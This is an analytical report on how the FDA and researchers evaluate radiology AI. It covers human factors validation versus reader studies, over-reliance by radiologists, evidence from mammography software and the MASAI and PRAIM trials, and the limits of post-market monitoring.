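| Users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it at least once among 15 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 1% | 14% |

Fifteen people are therefore enough to find most of the common problems, which are often the ones a designer can fix. They are too few to show that an error is rare. If none of the 15 makes a particular error, its true rate could still be as high as 18%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A test would need about 114 participants for a 90% chance of seeing an error with a 2% rate at least once. A radiologist who read 50 X-rays a day and made that error on 2% of them would make it about once a day.

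### Which submissions need validation data

For years, manufacturers weren't always sure whether the FDA wanted human factors results, especially in a 510(k). In 2016 the FDA drafted a list of device types for which it wanted these results. In December 2022 it replaced that list with a draft that sorted submissions by risk. FDA (2026) announced the final version on 29 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

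FDA staff explained the three categories in the town hall *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

| Category | What the manufacturer submits | FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a short summary | A better algorithm for detecting gastrointestinal lesions, with the same interface |
| 2 | Reasons for not submitting validation data | A new single-use blood lancet with a retracting blade |
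| 3 | A full report with validation testing | A colour touchscreen to replace a monochrome screen for programming an implanted pump |

A manufacturer finds its submission's category by answering up to four questions. Decision Point A is whether the submission modifies an authorised device or reuses human factors work from one of the company's similar interfaces. If so, Decision Point B is whether the interface, users, uses, settings, training or labelling have changed. If none of these has changed, the submission is in Category 1. All other submissions go to Decision Point C, which is whether a new device has critical tasks, or whether a modification adds or affects any. If not, the submission is in Category 2.

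In the 2022 draft, a yes at that point led straight to Category 3. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, identifies the new Decision Point D as the only notable substantive change. At this step, the manufacturer can argue that the FDA does not need new validation data because similar interfaces have a long history of use, the interface is simple, or the existing risk controls are adequate. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, says that for a modified device, this argument should include objective evidence that the controls still work.

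The categories affect only what the manufacturer sends to the FDA. FDA staff confirmed that a device in Category 1 must meet the same standard of validation as a similar one in Category 3, and they recommended that manufacturers keep the records. Lenz expects that FDA inspectors may examine those records more closely. In Lenz's experience, reviewers expect human factors results, so a company that leaves them out should be ready to supply them.

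The nodule software is a new device with critical tasks, so its manufacturer would reach Decision Point D. The FDA's description of a complex interface mentions programming, monitoring, maintenance and many steps or connections. The manufacturer could plausibly argue for Category 2, because circles on an X-ray involve almost none of these and radiologists have used similar marks for more than 20 years. But a simple interface doesn't make over-reliance less likely, since a radiologist can rely on a circle, or on the lack of one, without pressing a button.

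The gastrointestinal example raises a similar problem. The FDA reasons that improving the algorithm doesn't change how users interact with the software if the screen looks the same. That is true for errors such as pressing the wrong button, but a new algorithm changes which lesions the software marks and misses, and users who learn that it has improved may check it less. A manufacturer can also establish the new version's accuracy with standalone tests, as Lunit did for its update. An improved algorithm could therefore reach hospitals without the manufacturer submitting a new usability test or reader study.

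### The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA addressed the interpretation of AI output more directly in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for all medical devices that contain AI. The draft defines usability partly as whether users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" from the device. By that definition, it is a usability problem if a radiologist takes an X-ray the AI left unmarked as proof of healthy lungs, even if all the device's controls work.

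The draft is less clear about which test should detect the problem. The FDA begins the validation section by referring to "performance validation (including human factors validation)", which makes usability testing part of performance validation. A few paragraphs later, it treats the two as separate. Performance validation there covers the model's statistical performance and whether the device meets its specifications, while human factors validation covers whether all intended users can achieve their goals safely. The most sensible reading is that a manufacturer needs both kinds of evidence and that neither can replace the other, but the FDA doesn't state this outright.

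The FDA would put more weight on standalone accuracy for some devices and on the human-AI team for others. For the team, it would ask whether the intended user with the new device does "the same or better" than the user alone or with another device. This test is looser than the special controls for detection and diagnosis aids, which require readers to improve. A device that left accuracy unchanged but halved the reading time could pass the draft's test and still fail the special controls. Only the special controls are binding, so the manufacturer of the nodule software would still have to show an improvement.

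The draft is more definite about imaging. Reader studies "typically serve as the primary performance evaluation" for AI that aids clinical decisions, because they show the benefit when the intended user works with the AI. The FDA also suggests analysing results by the user's skill level where relevant.

Appendix D covers usability testing for devices that do not need a full human factors validation report. The 2016 method concentrates on serious harm, but in the appendix the FDA warns that manufacturers may also have to evaluate and address "any potential risk associated with misuse, including misinterpretation". Suppose a radiologist accepts a false circle and the patient has an unnecessary CT scan. The radiation dose is small and the patient comes to no lasting harm, so a manufacturer could decide that this error does not make judging the circle a critical task. Under Appendix D, it would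 still have to consider the error. The FDA largely lets manufacturers choose their testing method, but they must justify the choice if they rely on the results to show that a risk control works.

The appendix also gives a reason not to depend on a qualified user. The FDA writes that people may not be able to easily and independently verify whether an AI device's recommendations are appropriate. It expects more difficulty when users have little training in interpreting model output, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism and when updates keep changing it. Radiologists can check the image but not the model's reasons, and years of reading X-rays don't teach them how a particular model fails.

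Even so, the draft's section on risk assessment refers to information that is missing, unclear, misunderstood or misused, without mentioning over-reliance. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, interpret this to include over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias. Both work for Emergo by UL, which sells human factors services, but their reading is a natural one. They suggest displaying the software's confidence and requiring users to check its output when confidence is low. This would help when the software circles a finding with low confidence, but not when it misses a nodule with high confidence.

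When the American College of Radiology asked for more examples of how to assess the human-device team, it complained that the draft covers users' interaction with AI output only "in general terms of human factors or reader studies". The draft's own worked example, a sample public summary for an imaginary program that screens heart tracings for "Disease X", supports the complaint. According to the summary, doctors should combine the result with their own judgement, which matters a lot because the program's positive results are right only 55% of the time. Yet the clinical study of 25,000 patients measures how the model performs alone, and the only sentence on human factors testing states that the company did it. Heart tracings fall under different rules from X-rays, but the example still doesn't show manufacturers how to test the human-device team.

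The FDA has not yet finalized the draft guidance. It was on the lower-priority B-list in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the head of the agency's device centre planned to issue the final version. By October, the FDA had moved it to the top-priority list for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

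Manufacturers that sell in other countries also follow IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices. Its process is similar to the FDA's. The manufacturer identifies the situations in which a use error could lead to harm, improves the interface through formative evaluations and tests the final version in a summative evaluation. The standard sets no minimum number of participants. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias. However, a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still miss a cancer that the AI didn't mark. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk AI in medical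 devices to 2 August 2028.

### The two kinds of test compared

| | Human factors validation | Reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the intended users perform the critical tasks without errors that could cause serious harm? | Do the intended users interpret images more accurately with the device? |
| Comparator | Usually none; investigators compare what people do with correct use | The same or similar readers without the device, or with another device |
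| Sample | At least 15 people per user group, each working through a few scenarios | Often 4 to 25 readers and a few hundred images |
| Endpoint | Each use error, its cause and whether a design change could prevent it | Change in AUC, sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals |
| What it misses | Rare errors, and whether users are more or less accurate than they would be alone | Why readers went wrong, problems outside the reading itself, and losses on the few cases where the output is wrong |

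Usability tests and reader studies use different samples because they support different kinds of conclusion. One observation can prove that a message is confusing, but proving that a device improves accuracy takes more than one reading, because a radiologist might have given the same answer without the device.

### A risk analysis for the nodule software

A simple risk analysis for the nodule software might contain these five errors.

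| Radiologist's task | Possible error | Possible harm | Test more likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the software has analysed the image | Takes a failed analysis for a clear result | Missed cancer | Human factors validation |
| Know which threshold is in use | Assumes that the software marks faint nodules when it does not | Missed cancer | Human factors validation |
| Judge each circle | Accepts a false circle | Needless CT scan, occasionally a biopsy | Reader study |
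| Judge each circle | Dismisses a correct circle | Missed cancer | Reader study |
| Search the rest of the image | Searches less because the software has already looked | Missed cancer | Neither, reliably |

The last error is over-reliance. Under the FDA's definition, a use error occurs when the user does something different from what the manufacturer expected, with a result the user did not intend. Over-reliance fits if the manufacturer expects radiologists to search the whole image. The definition excludes errors caused by device failure alone, but here the software misses the nodule and the radiologist also fails to find it. Such cases fall where hazards from use and hazards from device failure overlap in a diagram in the 2016 guidance.

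Over-reliance is harder to detect in a test than to define. In the earlier example of software that marks 90 of 100 nodules, readers found 6 of the 10 unmarked nodules without the software but only 4 with it. Suppose 15 similar radiologists in a human factors validation each use the software to read an X-ray with one of these unmarked nodules, and nine miss it. The investigators ask why, and all nine reply that they did not see it.

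About six of the nine who missed the nodule would have missed it without the software too, but the investigators can't know that because they have no unaided readings. They might decide that the nodule was faint and the design was not at fault, or they might blame the software for all nine misses. The interviews don't help, because people who search less carefully may not realise it. The FDA wants validation tests to capture errors whether or not users are aware of them. An observer can easily see someone press the wrong button, but an incomplete search can look much like a complete one.

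Asking radiologists what they know about the software doesn't solve the problem either. All 15 might correctly answer that it misses one nodule in 10 and that they should search the whole image. This would show that they understood the instructions, but not that they follow them on the fortieth X-ray of the morning.

A reader study does include unaided readings, but it averages the loss on unmarked nodules with the gains on marked ones. In this example, overall sensitivity rises, so the device passes. The manufacturer can therefore complete both tests properly and never learn about the loss.

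### What a combined study would measure

A single project could cover the gap. The FDA's closest suggestion, made in Appendix D for more complex AI devices, is a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. For the nodule software, the team could extend its crossover study of 12 radiologists and 300 X-rays.

The team would first estimate the average benefit from the original 300 images, as before. It would then add a second set that includes more nodules the software failed to mark. If the software marks 90% of nodules, the team would have to run it on about 500 more X-rays with nodules to find 50 unmarked ones. It would mix these 50 with correctly marked nodules and healthy images, so that readers could not assume an X-ray without circles contained a missed nodule. The team must keep the second set's results out of the main estimate, because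 it chose those cases based on how the software performed.

The extra images make the loss measurable. Suppose the change in the share of readers who find a nodule varies from one unmarked nodule to another with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With only the 10 unmarked nodules in the original set, a measured loss of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. With 60 it would be about 6 points. (Both margins would be somewhat wider after allowing for differences between readers.)

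The radiologists should read the original set first, because the software might miss half the nodules in the second set, and readers who noticed would trust it less. Withholding the correct answers would make the failures harder to notice.

The human factors part would come last, since questions about missed nodules would make the readers more careful. With three more radiologists, the team would have the recommended 15. It could stage a failed analysis and a change of threshold, watch what the radiologists do and interview them about the causes of any errors. Eye tracking during the earlier readings could help distinguish nodules that readers never looked at from nodules they saw and dismissed. Hiding the circles until the radiologist has finished searching might help with the first kind of miss, but would probably do less for the second. The team could then test the new design on the same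 kind of cases, as the FDA expects for any risk control.

The results would also help hospitals where the software is less accurate than it was in the study. In the example with 100 nodules, readers' sensitivity rises by 7.8 points on marked nodules and falls by 20 points on unmarked ones. The gain and the loss cancel out when the software marks about 72% of nodules. Suppose a hospital has older X-ray machines on which the software marks only 65%. If its radiologists respond to the circles as the readers in the study did, their sensitivity will be about 2 percentage points lower with the software than without it.

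## What trials and routine clinical use have shown

Researchers use reader studies to predict what will happen when radiologists use a device on patients. They can check those predictions best in mammography, because companies have sold detection software for mammograms in the United States since 1998 and cancer registries record which women developed cancer after a negative result.

### Older mammography software

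The first product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, scanned film mammograms with a laser and marked suspicious areas on a monitor. The radiologist had to read the films first, then switch on the marks and look again at the marked areas. FDA (1998) announced the approval and wrote that the device had raised the share of cancers radiologists detected from about 80% to almost 88%. The manufacturer had run the studies, in which readers reviewed more than 40,000 mammograms.

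Other early studies had equally promising results. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected 427 earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of the 427 already looked suspicious enough to recall the woman. Software marked the cancer in 89 of those 115, and the paper concludes that the software could have cut the miss rate by 77%. That holds only if radiologists act on every correct mark and still find every cancer they would have found alone.

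AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reports that Timothy Freer found 20% more cancers with CAD software among 12,860 women at a breast centre in Texas, without an undue rise in recalls. Radiologists there recorded one reading without the software, then a second with its marks. As in a sequential reader study, this design counts the extra cancers but not any that a radiologist missed by searching less carefully in the first reading.

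Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payment for the software in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. Researchers then linked mammograms from ordinary US practices to cancer registries, with these results:

| | Seven centres, before and after installing it (1998–2002) | 66 centres, without and with it (2003–2009) |
|---|---|---|
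| Mammograms | 84,900 and 31,186 | 129,807 and 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% and 84.0% | 87.3% and 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% and 87.2% | 91.4% and 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 and 4.20 | 4.1 and 4.1 |

At the seven centres, biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous, rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. The software was good at marking calcifications, specks that are often a sign of DCIS.

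NEJM Clinician summarises a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006. Specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at centres that adopted the software, and sensitivity did not change. The increase in false alarms was therefore much smaller than previously reported, but there was still no sign of the promised improvement in cancer detection.

None of these comparisons was randomised, and some centres may have used the software on harder cases. The analysts adjusted for factors including the women's age, breast density and time since their last mammogram. A true gain of eight cancers in every 100 should still have been visible across more than 600,000 mammograms, unless the women screened with the software were very different in some way that nobody recorded.

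### Why the early gains disappeared

False marks probably explain much of this. The software put two to four of them on a typical woman's mammograms. Even if it also marked one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women, the radiologist had to pick that mark out of 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. This is much easier in an enriched test set, because a far larger share of the marks are right.

Radiologists may also have trusted the software when it marked nothing. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. This is weak evidence of harm because it comes from a subgroup analysis and the two groups of women may have differed. The result fits Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, in which readers with prompts recognised fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked.

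A third possibility is that radiologists did not use the software as the FDA had described. A radiologist with 80 mammograms to read can shorten the first search, knowing that the software's marks will follow, or turn the marks on immediately. The practice data don't show how often this happened. Inexperience with the software is a less likely explanation, because leaving out each radiologist's first year of using it did not change the results for 2003 to 2009.

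### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

Radiologists also read differently when they know they are in a study. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, tested this without any software. Nine experienced radiologists each rated an enriched set of mammograms that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with a set common to all nine. On average, they had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another.

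When radiologists working without a device read worse in the laboratory than in the clinic, a device has more mistakes to correct in the laboratory. Suppose they miss 16 of 100 cancers in the clinic and 22 in the laboratory. If the device marks 80% of the missed cancers and the radiologists accept half of those marks, they find 6.4 more cancers in the clinic and 8.8 more in the laboratory. But they might also check the marks less carefully in the laboratory. The study by Gur and colleagues doesn't show which effect is larger, because its readers had no device.

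If the wider spread between readers in the laboratory extends to how they respond to a device, a reader study needs more radiologists to reach a given margin of error. It may also exaggerate how many of them do worse with the device.

### What the AI does in three European studies

Newer AI is more accurate than the software of 1998, and three large European studies have tested it in working screening programmes. All three programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The studies each used AI differently, and none tested the standard US reader-study task, in which one radiologist reads with the AI's marks on the screen.

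MASAI, a Swedish trial, is the only one of the three studies that randomised women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe PRAIM, a German study, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, the third study.

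| Study | What the AI did | What people could override |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and supported detection | The AI's findings; a radiologist made every recall decision |
| PRAIM | Tagged likely normal mammograms in the worklist, and raised an alert if a radiologist dismissed a very suspicious one | Both the tag and the alert |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Read independently, and sent suspicious mammograms to a consensus meeting | The AI's suspicion, at the meeting |

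In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's result when they read, so it couldn't sway their first opinion. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. This is good evidence for AI as a separate reader, but it doesn't show much about whether a radiologist who can see the AI's marks catches its errors.

### MASAI and interval cancers

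The MASAI investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI, Transpara, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. This rate measures safety better than the number of cancers found, because it includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

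| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators had decided beforehand to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its non-inferiority margin but did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

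Sensitivity improved significantly, mainly because radiologists found more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported arm, but that arm had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The remaining 1.2 are cancers that a later screening round would have found or that would never have caused the woman problems.

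The panel thinks the extra cancers are a real benefit, because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but harmless tumours would tend to look like that too. A better sign is that the AI-supported arm had fewer of the more worrying interval cancers, including invasive ones (75 against 89) and larger ones (38 against 48), though the investigators present these counts as descriptive. If the extra cancers were mostly ones found earlier, the AI-supported arm should have fewer cancers in the next screening round.

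MASAI is the strongest evidence so far that radiologists can use AI in screening without adding risk overall. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% because many women had one reader instead of two. If radiologists had relied on the AI badly enough to outweigh its help, interval cancers should have risen sharply, but they did not. However, the trial measured only the net effect, so any loss from automation bias can't be separated from any gain from the AI's marks.

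MASAI also doesn't directly show how AI would affect screening in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The equivalent US trial would compare one radiologist reading with AI to one reading without it. US radiologists also recall far more women, about 9% in older practice data compared with about 2% in MASAI's interim results, and they might respond differently to the AI's marks.

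The software has also changed since the trial. In Norwegian screening data, MASAI's version of Transpara gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would leave about half as many of these cancers to a single radiologist. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

### PRAIM and what radiologists did with the alerts

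PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites, gives the most detailed record of radiologists accepting and overruling AI in routine work. Its software, Vara, tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist, but two radiologists still read each of them. Vara also had a "safety net" that showed an alert after a radiologist called a mammogram clear if the software had rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious location and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

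Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the radiologists overruled the software in both directions.

| | Safety-net alert | "Normal" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 2,233 alerts shown | 154,891 tagged |
| Radiologists' response | Accepted 1,077 alerts | Sent 8,032 mammograms to a consensus meeting |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

More than one in three recalls after an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 95 recalls of women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more detected cancers and 15% fewer recalls than the control group.

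By these figures, radiologists found 20 cancers in exams the AI had tagged as normal, but also raised 1,885 false alarms. Whether that was worth it is partly a value judgement. The figures leave out any cancers in the tagged exams that the radiologists also missed. Those would appear only as interval cancers, which PRAIM had not yet reported.

The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected are uncertain for the same reason. Some rejections spared healthy women a recall, and others may have led to missed cancers. The programme might also have found some of the 204 cancers without AI, since the second radiologist might have suspected them independently.

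Overall, the adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) accounted for about 0.6 per 1,000 of the increase, and the rise in invasive cancers detected could be due to chance.

The result was adjusted because PRAIM was observational and the radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. They could see the AI's normal tag before they chose. Some read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that they wanted for difficult cases. This put more of the suspicious mammograms in the control group. The investigators had not foreseen this, so they had to change their analysis plan. The new analysis gave most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given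 the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The result for cancers has the same direction before and after adjustment, but the result for recalls reverses, so the conclusion that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the statistical model. The investigators tested the model in several ways, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where there should be none. These tests make a large remaining bias less likely, but a randomised trial would not have needed them. Some of the investigators worked for Vara's maker.

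The PRAIM results still provide a plausible reason why newer AI does better than the software of 1998. About one in 11 safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one useful mark in thousands for the older software, even on optimistic assumptions. Radiologists also recorded an opinion before seeing any alert. That safeguard did not apply to the normal tag, which was visible from the start. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have been faster because the tagged images were easy, or because they searched them less thoroughly.

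### How few devices have trials

Most imaging AI has not been tested in a trial like MASAI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the review that TechTarget covered, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a registered trial, compared with 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices.

Most of the 34 trials found across all specialties were small. Nine had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine had more than 500. The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 trials, workflow in three, and patients' health in three. Twelve of the 34 had posted results.

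The review can also miss trials such as MASAI. MASAI tested Transpara, which is FDA-cleared, but the researchers would have counted the trial only if one of the FDA's public summaries linked to it.

More devices count as clinically tested under broader definitions. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that 505 of 903 devices had some clinical performance study at the time of clearance. A randomised trial is a much stricter standard, and only six of the public summaries for the 691 devices cleared through 2023 reported data from one.

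Live-care studies outside mammography have mostly measured something other than patients' health. In Huang and colleagues' work on draft reports and in *From Bench to Bedside*, for example, experts judged the reports. Unlike laboratory studies, these studies can show whether radiologists' reports get better or worse in a real department, but not whether a patient with a collapsed lung or a bleed in the brain fares better.

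### False alerts when disease is rare

Users have found that accurate software for detecting brain haemorrhage can disappoint in routine use. If 200 of 10,000 ordinary head scans show a bleed, software with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity raises 190 correct alerts and 490 false ones.

Most of the correct alerts don't help either, because the radiologist would have seen the bleed anyway. If radiologists would have missed 6 of the 200 bleeds and the software flags 5 of those 6, there are 98 false alerts for each additional bleed it could help catch. At a minute per false alert, that takes a little over an hour and a half. Catching the bleed would be worth that time if the radiologist still took the correct alert seriously after so many false ones.

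Del Gaizo and colleagues found much of this frustration when they surveyed 65 radiologists who used an FDA-cleared product. Only 12 thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Seven said the software made them faster. Twenty said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions, a harm that would not appear in a count of errors unless it led them to change a correct report.

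Specialists in brain imaging were more negative than the other radiologists. Of the 23 specialists, 12 said false alerts took more time than they were worth, compared with 10 of the 42 others. This fits the error model, since experts make fewer mistakes for the software to correct. Some radiologists also complained that the AI result arrived after they had dictated the report, which can't happen in a reader study where every result is ready in advance.

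The survey recorded opinions, and unhappy users may be more willing to respond. Twenty-three of the 65 did agree that the software made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, but the survey did not measure whether they were right.

### Loss of unassisted skill

Radiologists who read with AI for years might become worse at reading without it, and a reader study that lasts a few weeks could not detect this.

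The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 researchers reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark polyps. Doctors found adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers compared two periods without randomising, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Colonoscopy also differs from radiology because the doctor has to steer a camera and search live video.

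The older mammography data give a small reason to doubt that radiologists lose skill by using AI. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software typically used it for 93% of them, but their sensitivity without it was 89.6%, no lower than other radiologists'. However, that software was wrong so often that its users had to keep judging for themselves, and an AI that is nearly always right gives them much less practice at disagreeing with it.

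If radiologists' skill fades, they become a weaker safeguard just as the hospital comes to depend on the device, and later reader studies would hide the problem. Suppose radiologists find 80% of nodules unaided before a hospital buys the software and 85% with it. After five years, they find 76% unaided and 84% with it. A new study would show a gain of 8 points instead of 5, although patients are worse off than in the software's first year. To detect the loss, a hospital would need to test its radiologists without AI before it installs the software and again at intervals, and compare the scores.

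### What monitoring can detect

Companies and professional bodies have offered monitoring after sale in exchange for less testing before it, so it matters which failures monitoring can find. The largest US effort to monitor imaging AI is Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry. According to the college's December 2025 letter to the FDA, software at each hospital collects the AI's output, the radiologist's final report, the AI's version number and details of the scan and scanner. The software removes the patient's identity and does not send the images. The registry tracks how often the AI and the reports agree over time, and compares that rate between groups of patients and between hospitals.

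Monitoring can reveal problems that no study done before sale could have detected. If a hospital replaces a scanner and agreement falls from 94% to 85% on that machine alone, somebody should investigate, as they should if agreement falls after a software update or if disagreements are far more common in one group of patients than in the rest. Monitoring can also show that scans never reached the AI, for example because a technician renamed a protocol. Early warning is valuable because serious problems can emerge soon after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had been subject to a product recall or similar action, nearly half of those within a year of clearance.

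The registry measures how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's report, so it counts the AI as right whenever the radiologist repeats its error. Agreement can therefore rise even as the reports get worse. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans every year, and radiologists accept all of its correct output. In the first year they correct 80 of the errors and repeat 20, so the AI agrees with 920 reports. Three years later they check less and correct only 50, so the AI agrees with 950 reports, but the number of wrong reports has risen from 20 to 50.

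| | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that radiologists correct | 80 | 50 |
| AI errors that reach the signed report | 20 | 50 |
| Agreement between AI and report | 92% | 95% |

The registry would show the product improving while the number of wrong reports more than doubled. The college knows that automatic scoring can be flawed and wants experts to review the cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagree. In the fourth year, such a review would examine the 50 errors that radiologists had corrected but miss the 50 that reached patients.

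A second radiologist who read a random sample without the AI's output could find some of those 50 errors, but errors in screening are too rare for this to work well. At MASAI's rate of about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a sample of 500 clear mammograms would include fewer than one on average, and the second radiologist might miss it too.

Linking the results to cancer registries, as the researchers did for the older software, avoids this problem but takes years and very large samples. Those researchers estimated they would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the software's effect on sensitivity with high power. A national registry could reach that number if it collected diagnoses as well as reports. The college plans to connect Assess-AI to patients' health records, which would move it toward collecting diagnoses.

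Hospitals could learn more and sooner if their software recorded the radiologist's first opinion, as PRAIM's safety net did. The college already recommends logging whether users accept or override the AI's output, but a log of final decisions doesn't show whether a radiologist agreed with the AI all along or gave up a correct opinion.
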